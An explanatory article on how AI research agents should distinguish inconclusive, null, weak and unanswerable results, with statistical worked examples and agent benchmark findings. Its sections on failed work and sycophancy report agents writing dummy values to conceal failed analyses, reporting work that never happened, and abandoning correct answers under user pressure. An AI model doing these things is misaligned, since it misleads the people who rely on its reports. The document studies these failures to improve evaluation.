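# When an AI system should report an analysis as inconclusive

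## What an analysis can conclude

A research agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and reports what it found, all with little human help. Often the result leans one way without settling the question. The agent can then state a weak conclusion, which favours one answer with limited confidence or limited scope, or write an inconclusive report, saying that it did the analysis and that the evidence does not settle the question. Scientists faced this choice long before AI systems did, and most of the concepts that describe it come from statistics.

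Whether to report an analysis as inconclusive has become a pressing choice because agents now do so much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. That figure measures running time rather than useful output, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, compared with 23% in March, though researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Some agents already carry out whole studies. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues,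 2026) tested eight agents on 100 tasks built from published science, which they worked through from first hypothesis to self-reviewed report without human intervention. After such a run, a person may read only the agent's last sentence.

### Six possible verdicts

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) illustrates how the verdicts differ with an invented study of whether a red deer stag's heart rate changes between walking and rutting. The researcher decides beforehand to ignore any difference under 10 beats a minute, because the equations that turn heart rate into energy use are off by about that much. Ten beats a minute is therefore the smallest effect that matters, and the person asking would act as if a smaller one did not exist.

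Any such study measures some deer for some of the time, so its estimate comes with a confidence interval. This is a range of effect sizes, computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, commonly 95%. Loosely, it holds the values that the data have not ruled out, and a wide interval means that they have ruled out little. With figures made up to fit, the deer study could end in any of these ways:

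| Verdict | Last sentence of the report | What the reader can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Supported conclusion | "Heart rate is 15 to 25 beats lower during walking." | Act on it |
| Weak conclusion | "Heart rate is probably lower during walking, by anything from 1 to 22 beats." | Lean on it where a mistake is cheap |
| Null result | "Any difference is smaller than 8 beats, which is too small to matter." | Stop looking |
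| Inconclusive report | "The difference could be zero, or walking could lower heart rate by 20 beats." | Collect more data of the same kind |
| Unanswerable question | "The recordings do not show when the deer were rutting." | Find different data or change the question |
| Work that failed or was not done | "The script crashed on most of the files and I compared nothing." | Fix the script and run it again |

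The verdicts are kept separate because each calls for a different next step, as the right-hand column shows. A reader given the wrong label will take the wrong step, such as paying for another season of recordings that lack the same crucial field.

The hardest distinction is between a weak conclusion and an inconclusive report, because the same numbers can fit either. In the inconclusive row, the best single estimate might well be 9 beats lower during walking. One agent could write "probably lower" and another "inconclusive", and neither would have made a statistical mistake. Which is right depends on how strongly the evidence must favor one direction, and that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A reader making a low-stakes, reversible decision loses a useful hint if the agent reports a real tendency as inconclusive. But if the agent presents noise as a "suggestive trend",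 the next study could easily reverse the direction it reported.

Some questions cannot be answered from the available data, however careful the analysis. Agents can recognise such a question and still fail to report it as unanswerable. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from the data they gave to agents. The agents noted that the remaining data did not support an answer, but still gave the original one. Someone who read only the final answer, and not the working notes, would not know that the data did not support it.

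Some agents also return a "mixed" verdict. *OmniScientist* (2026) lists the system's own verdicts on 36 studies it ran: 16 supported, 17 mixed, 2 refuted and 1 missing because the experiment ran out of steps. Mixed here means that part of the hypothesis held. It combines verdicts on several sub-questions, and readers would be better served by seeing each one separately. None of the 36 studies was labelled inconclusive, perhaps because the evidence always settled something or because the system had no such label.

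### "No effect found" and "no effect"

The most damaging mistake is to confuse an inconclusive report with a null result. It usually starts with a significance test, which yields a *p*-value, the probability of data at least as far from "no effect" as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, a *p*-value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A larger one means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect, and they might be equally unsurprising if there were a large effect.

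Two non-significant results can support different conclusions, as Halsey's example of heart rate in deer shows. In one version of the study, the data rule out a difference of 10 beats or more in either direction (the interval might run from 7 beats lower to 6 beats higher), which is a useful null result. In the other version, the data rule out a large increase but not a drop of well over 10 beats. Halsey considers these data inconclusive and says the researcher needs more, although many researchers would see the ordinary test's *p* = 0.245 and write that heart rate does not differ.

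The two cases differ largely in statistical power, the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. A study with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. With 30% power it misses the effect seven times in ten, so "no significant effect" is the likely result whether or not the effect exists. Because power depends on the assumed effect size, "the study had 80% power" means little unless the reader knows that size.

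Human researchers, at least in psychology, usually mistake a non-significant finding for the absence of an effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake. Their coding was strict, because it counted soft phrases such as "the groups were similar" and used the most revealing statement when an article made several. But 54% to 62% explicitly claimed that there was no effect in the wider population, and only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. Language models learned scientific prose from literature like this, which is a reason to expect the same mistake from agents, though it doesn't show how often they make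 it.

This mistake can persist even when studies are replicated. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments, treated 15 original effects as null results and counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) re-examined all 15. They tested whether each pair of studies could rule out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread), a generous limit for effects too small to matter. Only 4 of the 15 pairs could, and the other 11 were inconclusive. Reaching 11 successes under this test would require treating effects of more than two standard deviations as negligible, which hardly anyone would do.

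Pawel and colleagues also point out that treating non-significance as showing no effect creates a perverse incentive, because anyone can then "show" no effect by running a very small study. This matters for agents because they choose their own sample sizes and often have limited time or computing.

Some agents have written rules meant to prevent this confusion. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a group of agents that tests hypotheses on measurements taken from images. Its instructions allow the verdict "inconclusive" only when the result is not significant and the study had less than 80% power. A non-significant result from a study with more power counts as evidence against the hypothesis. This is better than the practice Murphy and colleagues found, because the agents at least have to consider power, but the rule still goes wrong near its cutoffs. Suppose a study has exactly 80% power to detect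 some effect, and its result falls just short of significance. The estimate is then about 0.7 times that effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.4 times it. The agents would call the hypothesis refuted even though the data are compatible with an effect larger than the one the study was designed to detect. Comparing the interval with the smallest effect that matters, as Halsey does, avoids this problem.

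### "Inconclusive" and "I did not finish"

A reader who sees "inconclusive" assumes that the analysis tested the question fairly and the evidence fell short. If the code actually crashed, the reader has learned nothing about the question but thinks they have. They may drop a good idea, or pay for more data when the existing data would have been enough.

One remedy is to record whether the work ran separately from what it showed. In *EviGraph* (2026), agents first mark each experiment as valid, failed or missing, and are instructed never to infer a successful run from a plan or code alone. A separate field holds the verdict on the hypothesis, which can be supported, mixed, unsupported or not assessable. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when scoring agents. It classifies a run that ends early because a connection failed as an infrastructure failure,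 and counts only completed answers as evidence about scientific reasoning.

Other systems merge the categories. *EvoScientist* (2026) labels a proposal "failed" if the agent found no code that would run or if the proposed method did worse than existing ones, and it gives the reason in brackets. It labels every other proposal "ValidatedOrInconclusive", without recording whether the method did better than existing ones or could not be distinguished from them.

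Failed work is also hard to spot because it often looks finished. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "silent failure", in which an agent ends a task without any error message but with wrong or incomplete output. *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks, lists among its failure types dummy or formulaic values that an agent wrote in place of real results, in some cases to conceal a failed analysis. Fei and colleagues distinguish reporting work that never happened from drawing a conclusion that goes beyond a real experiment, and they regard the first as more serious. Both are overclaiming, in the sense of reporting more than the work or the evidence supports, but readers have no way to discount a made-up result as they can an overstated one.

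An analysis can be inconclusive because the agent chose to stop early. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists some agents that write the scripts but never run the experiment, and others that run it on so few samples that the study has little power to detect anything. The second kind of agent can truthfully write that its results are inconclusive, but a reader would want to know that the agent chose to collect so little evidence. An honest report would give the number of samples the agent used and the number it could have used.

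### Two opposite errors

An agent can claim too much, or it can withhold a conclusion that the data support. Reporting "no effect" when the evidence is inconclusive claims too much, even though it sounds modest.

Claiming too much and withholding a sound conclusion harm different people. When an agent claims too much, it harms people who act on the claim and later researchers who build on it. Murphy and colleagues expect false claims of no effect to discourage others from studying the question and to disrupt policymaking. When an agent withholds a sound conclusion, the person who commissioned the analysis pays for more data than they needed, and people who would have benefited from the answer wait longer. This second error is also harder to notice, because an unnecessary "inconclusive" makes no claim that others could test and refute.

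Counting either error requires knowing the correct answer independently of the analysis. This is rarely possible in real research, so most tests of agents use questions whose answers the testers already know. Testers also have to count both errors together, because an agent can always reduce one by accepting more of the other. For example, an agent that reports every analysis as inconclusive never makes a false claim, but it also never reports a real effect. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each agent saw 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to report whether its forecasting model would beat the historical average. An agent that answers "yes" freely will catch more of the real cases simply by raising more false alarms, so the study compared the agents with a standard statistical test at equal false-alarm rates.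 None of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test at detecting real predictability, and an agent built on an openly available model detected it less often than the test did.

Agents can make the choice less all-or-nothing by attaching a probability to each conclusion, which lets readers decide how much certainty they need. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match the share of claims that turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the conclusions an agent marks as 70% likely should be true. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that marks every yes-or-no claim as 50% likely, when half of them are true, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help readers tell which claims are true.

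The remaining option is to abstain, or decline to give an answer. An agent may abstain because it lacks permission or has not looked at the evidence. Reporting an analysis as inconclusive is a more demanding form of abstention, because the agent also claims that it did the analysis and that the evidence does not settle the question, and either claim can be false.

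## Checking whether the data can answer the question

Before estimating anything, an agent should ask whether unlimited data of the same kind would answer the question. If not, no analysis of those data can answer it, although the analysis may still produce a number that looks like an answer.

### Common reasons for a no

The simplest reason data can't answer a question is that nobody recorded the relevant information. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat et al., 2026) tests agents on questions about a fictional company with simulated sales, support and messaging software. Twelve of the questions require work across several systems. Two of those twelve are about information that no system stores, such as a Net Promoter Score (a survey measure of how likely customers are to recommend a company), so the only correct response is to say that the data don't contain the answer. Nine models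 each answered 33 questions three times and got between 42.4% and 76.8% right overall, but these scores don't show how often a model said that the data did not exist.

Sometimes an AI system has the records it needs but cannot link them. Gruenbaum and colleagues found this fault in one of their own early questions, whose answer key used an internal identifier to match each recorded call to a customer. The call software never shows users that identifier, so an agent could see both sets of records but could not match them as the key did.

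In other cases the comparison group is missing. If the researcher in the deer example had recorded heart rates only while the stags were rutting, no analysis could show how those rates differ from heart rates during walking. The time span or level of detail can also be wrong. One week of recordings cannot show a seasonal change, and daily averages cannot separate walking from rutting on the same day.

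Causal questions bring a further problem, which is harder to spot because the dataset can look complete. An unmeasured factor may affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. The two can then be correlated even if neither causes the other, and it may be impossible to tell how much of the correlation is causal.

### Why more rows do not help

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests agents on invented research problems, including one about irrigation and soil erosion. Farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating, but they irrigate only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil lets water through. Irrigation disturbs the topsoil and increases erosion, while permeable subsoil reduces erosion. Nobody measured permeability, so it is a hidden common cause of irrigation and erosion. The question is how much irrigation changes erosion on average across all fields.

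An effect is identifiable if its value can be worked out from the distribution of the recorded variables and assumptions about which variables affect which. This is impossible when two possible worlds would produce the same data but have different effects.

For example, suppose there are only two kinds of soil, each covering half of the fields, and a random half of the farmers on each kind are offered a sufficient subsidy while the rest get nothing.

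| Soil | Erosion without irrigation | Erosion with irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Permeable | 2 tons | 5 tons |
| Impermeable | 6 tons | Never observed |

Irrigation adds 3 tons of soil loss wherever farmers use it, but the obvious comparison, between irrigated fields and the others, makes it look almost harmless. Irrigated fields lose 5 tons on average, and the others lose about 4.7 tons because two-thirds of them have impermeable soil, which erodes more anyway. An analyst can't correct for this because the dataset doesn't record soil type.

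A better analysis uses the subsidy as an instrument, meaning a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment and is unrelated to the hidden cause. Average erosion is 5.5 tons among farmers offered the subsidy and 4 tons among the rest. The subsidy led half of the farmers who received it to irrigate, so the overall difference of 1.5 tons implies an effect of 3 tons per irrigated field, which is correct for permeable soil.

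But the question was about all fields, and nobody irrigates impermeable soil at any level of subsidy. If irrigation would add 3 tons there too, the average effect is 3 tons, but if it would add 9, the average is 6. The data would be the same either way. A million more rows would make the 3-ton estimate for permeable soil much more precise, but none would come from an irrigated field with impermeable soil.

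An experiment that irrigated randomly chosen fields of both kinds would settle the question. Measuring permeability would let the analyst compare fields with the same soil, which would remove the hidden common cause. In this simplified version, though, the data would also need to include some irrigated fields on impermeable soil. Alternatively, the analyst could assume that irrigation has the same effect on every field, which makes the answer 3 tons. An agent can't check this assumption against the data, so if it relies on the assumption, it has to say so and give a reason from outside the data.

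Data can lack a usable comparison group even when an effect is identifiable in theory. In another problem by Leban and colleagues, nearly all cases at one end of a common cause's range received the treatment and none did at the other end. An agent that checked only for hidden causes would have missed this lack of comparable cases. The true effect was 0.42, but different ways of adjusting for the common cause gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82. When the twelve agents they tested repeated the task, six gave a good interval on some runs and a badly wrong one on others.

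### How often agents notice

In their benchmark (first posted in July 2026 and later revised), Leban and colleagues generate every problem from a hidden causal model, so they know the true effect and whether the data can identify it. The agent gets a story, a dataset and a task. If the data can't identify the effect, the correct answer is to abstain, for instance by leaving the value empty.

Twelve language models were run as agents with the same tools, three times each, on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in a mix based largely on published causal studies, and in 16 of them the requested quantity is unidentifiable. The hard exam has 200 tasks, 56 of them with an unidentifiable quantity, and most of its data contain heavy measurement noise.

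The pass rate in the table below covers tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, including those where the agent should have abstained. The third column covers only right-or-wrong tasks that the data could answer. The last two columns give the share of correct choices about abstaining, among all tasks where the agent should have abstained or did abstain.

| Agent | Pass rate, realistic / hard | Answerable questions right, realistic | Abstention choices right, realistic | Abstention choices right, hard |
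|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% / 90% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% / 65% | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% / 69% | 89% | 73% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% / 65% | 96% | 59% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77% / 79% | 98% | 55% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% / 84% | 98% | 48% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% / 73% | 96% | 46% | 67% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 72% / 72% | 98% | 48% | 63% |
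| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% / 85% | 83% | 52% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 67% / 64% | 96% | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 67% / 58% | 90% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% / 47% | 89% | 29% | 35% |

On the realistic exam, most agents got nearly every answerable question right but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. Claude Fable 5.1's score on that exam partly reflects its provider's safety filter, which refused some tasks that the grader then counted as failures. GPT-6 Astra is the clear exception, with almost no abstention errors on either exam. So a strong model can check whether the data can answer the question, but being good at answering questions does not guarantee that it will.

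In almost all of these failures, the agents understood the story but misjudged what its causal structure allowed them to conclude. When asked to draw which variables affect which, the twelve agents reproduced the hidden structure perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Yet across both exams they claimed 796 times that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable. Of these claims, 502 were about problems built around an instrument, and another 243 were about larger problems that contained a variable resembling an instrument.

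The irrigation problem is one of them. Agents had to name the recorded variables an analyst must not adjust for, or report that the effect is not identifiable. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer in all three runs, and seven agents were wrong in all three. Claude Opus 4.8 justified its answer by assuming that effects add up, an assumption that isn't in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy can be used to find the effect only for farmers who respond to it. It then guessed that the exam's author wanted the simpler answer, because "the problem might not be that nuanced".

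Agents did much better on problems with a hidden common cause and two imperfect measurements of it. Ten of the twelve correctly abstained on more than 92% of those tasks in the hard exam. So they seem able to recognise a hidden cause, but many assume any valid instrument solves the problem.

Leban and colleagues arguably apply a strict standard. Many working economists would add an assumption and report an estimate, but an agent gets no credit on the benchmark for doing that or for reporting a range of possible effects. An agent that failed to abstain may therefore have produced a defensible analysis. Opus, however, made an assumption about irrigation that had no support in the story.

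Checking early also saves computation. On the hard exam, agents used a median of 116,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when they wrongly answered an unidentifiable question, compared with 26,000 when they correctly abstained. The agents that answered wrongly had often run a full estimation of a quantity that the data could not identify.

### Abstaining when the data do hold an answer

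False abstentions were less common, at 261 across both exams, and were concentrated in problems where an effect is identifiable despite a hidden common cause. In the textbook example, an unmeasured trait makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the trait does not affect tar directly, an analyst can still find the effect of smoking. The analyst estimates how much smoking raises tar, then how much tar raises cancer among people who smoke equally, and combines the two estimates. This method is called front-door identification.

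Agents that failed to recognize that a question was answerable typically saw the hidden cause and stopped. In one such problem, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA abstained in all three runs, while six other agents gave an estimate every time. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5 wrongly abstained more often than it wrongly claimed an effect was identifiable, so a general instruction to be more cautious would probably make its performance worse.

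Noisy data can also lead an agent to abstain for the wrong reason. Leban and colleagues gave two agents ten answerable tasks at three levels of measurement noise. Kimi K2.6 never abstained at the two lower levels. At the highest level it abstained on two tasks, both front-door problems, after writing code to estimate the effects. It said the effects were not identifiable, but the noise had only changed how precisely it could estimate them. The test was small, but the agent called two questions unanswerable when the noise justified, at most, reporting the results as inconclusive.

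The wording of a problem can have a similar effect. In another small test, the same two agents saw four different stories with the same numbers and causal structure. On a front-door problem, both abstained for the same two stories and tried to estimate the effect for the other two.

### What repeated runs and intervals add

A single abstention is weak evidence about what an agent would do next time. The hard exam contains 22 effect-estimation tasks where the effect is unidentifiable. Qwen 3.6 35B abstained at least once in three runs on 59% of them, but in all three runs on only 18%. The figures for Gemma 4 26B were 73% and 18%. GPT-6 Astra abstained every time on all 22. Running a weaker agent several times would expose many of its doubtful answers, because the runs would disagree. It would not expose errors the agent makes consistently, such as the seven agents' answers to the irrigation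 problem.

An estimate is not necessarily trustworthy just because the effect is identifiable. Leban and colleagues examined 2,231 intervals that agents had labelled as 95% intervals for identifiable effects, and only 39% contained the true value. The share was 79% with clean measurements and 29% with the noisiest. Even for GPT-6 Astra, it was only 46% overall.

In 72% of the cases where the interval missed the true value, the estimate was close but the interval was too narrow. These intervals would typically have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true value. An agent that makes this error can do every earlier step correctly and still report a supported conclusion when a correctly sized interval would have included zero.

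### Refusing for the right reason

An agent can abstain on the right questions without understanding why, and the reader then learns little. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether an agent abstains and whether it can explain why, using 5,147 short cases that each describe some evidence and a causal claim. Where the evidence is insufficient, the agent has to identify what is wrong with the inference, ask for the missing information and decline to endorse the claim until someone supplies it; it gets no credit for just saying "more research is needed".

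In one case, golfers who use a particular brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. An AI system that declines to draw a conclusion can help by pointing out that skill could explain the difference and asking whether anyone has compared equally skilled players using different balls. The user would then know what evidence to collect.

Geng and colleagues also score how often a model accepts valid claims and how often it rejects invalid ones, so a model can't score well by rejecting everything. On 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected every invalid claim, but Sonnet 4.5 accepted 60% of the valid ones and GPT-5.2 accepted 90%. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

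In a separate test on 1,000 cases, five models noticed the flaw between 77% and 91% of the time. Yet in about half of all cases, they named the flaw and endorsed the claim anyway. The agents that kept their original answer after researchers removed the evidence for it behaved similarly. To catch this error, a developer has to compare the agent's final answer with the problems listed in its notes.

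Pressure from the user makes some models less reliable. When Geng and colleagues challenged correct answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75% of them and GPT-5.2 abandoned 13%. A user who badly wants a result could talk Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of correctly saying that the data can't answer the question.

### A checklist, and when to narrow the question

An agent can make the check by answering these questions in writing before it estimates anything:

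1. What exact quantity does the question ask for, in which population and over what period?
2. Do the data record every variable this requires, and can the agent link the records?
3. Do the data contain both sides of the comparison, for every kind of case that the question covers?
4. Are the time span and level of detail right, and is it clear what happened first?
5. If the question is causal, what else could affect both the cause and the outcome? If any of it is unrecorded, what makes the effect identifiable anyway?
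6. Which assumptions does the answer need that the data cannot check, and what supports them?
7. Would unlimited rows of the same kind settle the question?

If the data cannot answer the question, the AI system should report what is missing and what measurement, experiment or assumption would fill the gap. It should call the question unanswerable with the available data rather than call the result inconclusive.

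An agent can often still use the data to answer a narrower question. In the irrigation example, it cannot give the average effect for all fields, but it can report that irrigation adds 3 tons of erosion on fields where the subsidy leads farmers to irrigate. This is the number an official needs to decide whether to keep the subsidy, but it is not enough to decide whether to make irrigation compulsory everywhere, because that rule would also cover the impermeable fields, where the data don't show irrigation's effect.

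The agent can also answer the original question conditionally, by saying what would follow under each plausible value of the missing information. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) treats this as part of a good refusal. If irrigation adds as much erosion on impermeable soil as on permeable soil, the average effect is 3 tons, and if it adds twice as much, the average is 4.5 tons. If the agent knows from another source that irrigation adds between 0 and 10 tons on impermeable soil, it could report that the average lies between 1.5 and 6.5 tons. That range would be enough for someone who only needs to know whether irrigation increases erosion on average.

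A narrower answer is worth giving when it could still affect the reader's decision and the agent says plainly that it has changed the question. The agent should state the change in the same sentence as the result, because a reader who sees "irrigation adds 3 tons" will assume it applies to every field.

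## Judging how strong the evidence is

Even when the data can answer the question, the agent still has to judge whether they contain enough evidence to settle it. Suppose a company emails a survey to its customers, 10% respond, and the company wants to know whether a reminder email would raise that rate. Reminders annoy some people, so the company decides beforehand that the smallest effect that matters is a rise of 2 percentage points. It picks at random who gets a reminder, so no hidden common cause can distort the comparison, and the main remaining problem is chance.

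### Reading the interval against zero and 2 points

The agent takes the difference between the two response rates and puts a 95% confidence interval around it. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two groups of *n* people, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would vary if the company repeated the experiment) is √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here are four ways the experiment could turn out:

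| Responses without reminder | Responses with reminder | Difference, in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 400 | 52 of 400 | 3.0 | −1.4 to 7.4 | Inconclusive |
| 400 of 4,000 | 408 of 4,000 | 0.2 | −1.1 to 1.5 | Null result |
| 400 of 4,000 | 520 of 4,000 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 | Weak conclusion |
| 400 of 4,000 | 560 of 4,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 to 5.4 | Supported conclusion |

The inconclusive interval contains both zero and 2, so the reminder might have no effect or a far larger one than the company needs. The interval for the null result contains zero but excludes 2. The interval for the supported conclusion lies above both numbers.

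The weak conclusion rules out an effect of zero but not one of 2 points, and it combines two claims of different strength. The evidence that reminders raise the response rate is very strong. The evidence that they raise it enough to be worth sending is weaker, because if the true effect were exactly 2 points, an estimate of 3 or more would still occur about 8% of the time. An agent should state the two claims separately. It can't reach this verdict from the estimate alone, because the inconclusive study has the same best estimate of 3 points.

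An interval can also fall entirely between zero and 2 points. With 40,000 customers in each group, 4,000 responses against 4,320 gives an interval of 0.4 to 1.2 points. This difference is statistically significant, and an agent that looked only at significance would tell the company that reminders work. But the difference is too small to matter, so the company should treat it as a null result.

These boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. An interval that ends at 1.9 points is almost the same evidence as one that ends at 2.1, so the agent should always report the interval with the verdict. The interval also has to be the right width, and the agents that Leban and colleagues tested often made theirs too narrow.

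### Remaining in doubt

An ordinary significance test has two outcomes, which people tend to read as "effect" and "no effect". Adding a third outcome, "inconclusive", lets the agent limit both kinds of false claim. For example, the agent could claim that reminders help only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, claim that they don't help enough only if the whole interval is below 2 points, and otherwise report the result as inconclusive. It would then wrongly claim that reminders help in about 2.5% of studies if they do nothing, and wrongly dismiss them in at most about 2.5% if they add 2 points or more.

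Those error rates hold for studies of any size, but an agent with a larger study gets an answer more often. If the true effect is 2 points, an agent with 400 customers per group will find the result inconclusive about 83% of the time, and one with 4,000 per group about 16% of the time. Without "inconclusive" as a third outcome, the agent would wrongly report "no effect" in most of those small studies.

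*When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (Wang, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI systems that solve partial differential equations, which describe phenomena such as the movement of shallow water. Each claim specifies a range in advance, such as a range for the average water height in a region. The evaluation then calculates a 95% range from the system's output. The claim is supported if the 95% range lies entirely within the claimed range, refuted if it lies entirely within a separate refutation range, and unknown otherwise. Missing and invalid ranges get their own labels, so that failed calculations are not counted as unknown.

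Wang found that in all three main comparisons, the most accurate method was not the one whose output most often supported the claims. One reason is that an error matters more when the true value is close to the edge of the claimed range. In the email example, being off by 1 point could change the company's decision if the true effect is 2.5 points, but is very unlikely to if the true effect is 10 points.

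### Why a *p*-value above 0.05 is not enough

The inconclusive study has a *p*-value of 0.18 and the null result has one of 0.77. A high *p*-value does not show that there is no effect, because it depends on both the size of the estimate and its precision, and very different studies can have the same value. For example, with 40,000 customers per group, 4,000 responses against 4,114 also gives *p* = 0.18, but the interval is −0.1 to 0.7 points, which is a clear null result.

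In an extreme case, each group has 40 customers, and 4 of them respond. The *p*-value is 1, the highest possible, but the interval runs from about −13 to 13 points, so the company has learned almost nothing.

Power explains part of the difference. If reminders add 2 points, a study with 400 customers per group has about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference, and one with 4,000 has about an 82% chance. An agent planning a study can calculate that it needs roughly 3,850 customers per group for 80% power. Once the data are in, the interval is more useful because it reflects the actual result. Some analysts recalculate power by assuming that the true effect equals the one they observed. This only restates the *p*-value (*p* = 0.05 always gives about 50% power), so it can't help tell a null result from an inconclusive one.

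### Testing for the absence of an effect that matters

Equivalence testing is a direct way to test for a null result. An equivalence test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary test checks whether they contradict the assumption that there is no effect.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to reject an effect of 2 points or more and the other to reject a drop of 2 points or more. Both must succeed, so the larger *p*-value is the one that counts. In the study with 408 responses, the estimate of 0.2 is 2.7 standard errors below 2 and 3.3 above −2, which gives *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.0005. The larger is well under 0.05. In the inconclusive study, the estimate is already above 2, so the first test cannot reject an effect that large (*p* = 0.67).

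At the 5% level, passing both tests is the same as having a 90% interval that lies entirely between −2 and 2. The 95% intervals in the table are therefore slightly stricter than the tests require.

Before starting an analysis, an agent can work out whether a null result is possible. With 400 customers per group and response rates near 10%, a 90% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit between −2 and 2. Such a study can detect a large effect, but it cannot establish that reminders make no difference worth having, so if it detects no effect, the result will be inconclusive. With 4,000 per group, an agent has about an 82% chance of passing the equivalence test if reminders do nothing, and a similar chance of detecting a 2-point effect if there is one.

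The weakness of equivalence testing is that someone has to choose the margin. An agent could turn the inconclusive study into a "null result" by deciding afterwards that anything under 8 points is negligible. The person who will use the answer should set the margin before the agent sees the data.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Significant results from small studies also mislead. Suppose reminders add exactly 2 points and many companies each test them on 400 customers per group. A study needs an estimate of roughly 4.4 points to reach significance, so every significant improvement a company announces will be at least double the true effect. The average announced improvement would be about 5.5 points. Roughly one in 70 of the significant results would wrongly show a decrease.

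This exaggeration can happen without any dishonesty, because the significance threshold removes the estimates that are close to the truth. But with 4,000 customers per group, the threshold is about 1.4 points and significant estimates average about 2.2, so the exaggeration is small.

The confidence interval can help show when a significant result is weak. If 60 of 400 customers who got a reminder responded, and 40 of 400 who didn't get one responded, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 9.6. This is significant (*p* = 0.03), but an agent should call the conclusion weak because the interval includes effects well under 2 points. The agent should also not use 5 points as a forecast, especially if it is reporting the result only because it was significant.

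### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike a *p*-value, it can provide evidence for no effect, and a value near 1 means the data barely distinguish the hypotheses.

To calculate it, the agent has to specify what effect sizes it would expect if there were an effect. Suppose it expects them to follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. It can then work out how probable the observed difference is under "no effect", where only chance moves the estimate away from zero, and under "some effect", where both chance and the effect move it.

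In the inconclusive study, the data are 1.06 times more probable if there is an effect than if there isn't, which is almost no evidence either way. In the study with 408 responses, the data are 4.4 times more probable if there is no effect. Someone who initially thought both hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability of no effect at about 81%. In the study with 520 responses, the data are about 1,000 times more probable if there is an effect.

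Those numbers depend heavily on the effect sizes the agent expected. If it had expected effects of around 1 point, the Bayes factor for the study with 408 responses would be only 1.7 in favor of no effect, which is almost no evidence. If it had expected effects of around 10 points, the Bayes factor would be 14, which is fairly strong evidence. An agent that reports a Bayes factor should say which effect sizes it assumed, explain why, and show whether other reasonable assumptions change the conclusion.

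The Bayes factor also tests a different question from the company's. A value of 1,000 is very strong evidence that the effect isn't zero, but the company wants to know whether it is at least 2 points. The agent could instead compare the hypothesis of an effect of at least 2 points against that of a smaller one, though the interval already shows most of what the company needs.

### Testing many things

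All these calculations assume that the agent ran one analysis chosen in advance. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

For example, an agent might find no overall effect among 4,000 customers per group and then check 20 regions with 200 customers per group in each. Even if reminders do nothing anywhere, the agent will probably find a significant effect in some region, in either direction. That effect will look large, because a region needs a difference of about 6 points to reach significance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Using the resulting threshold of 0.0025 for each region brings the chance of any false positive back down to about 5%, but makes real regional effects harder to detect.

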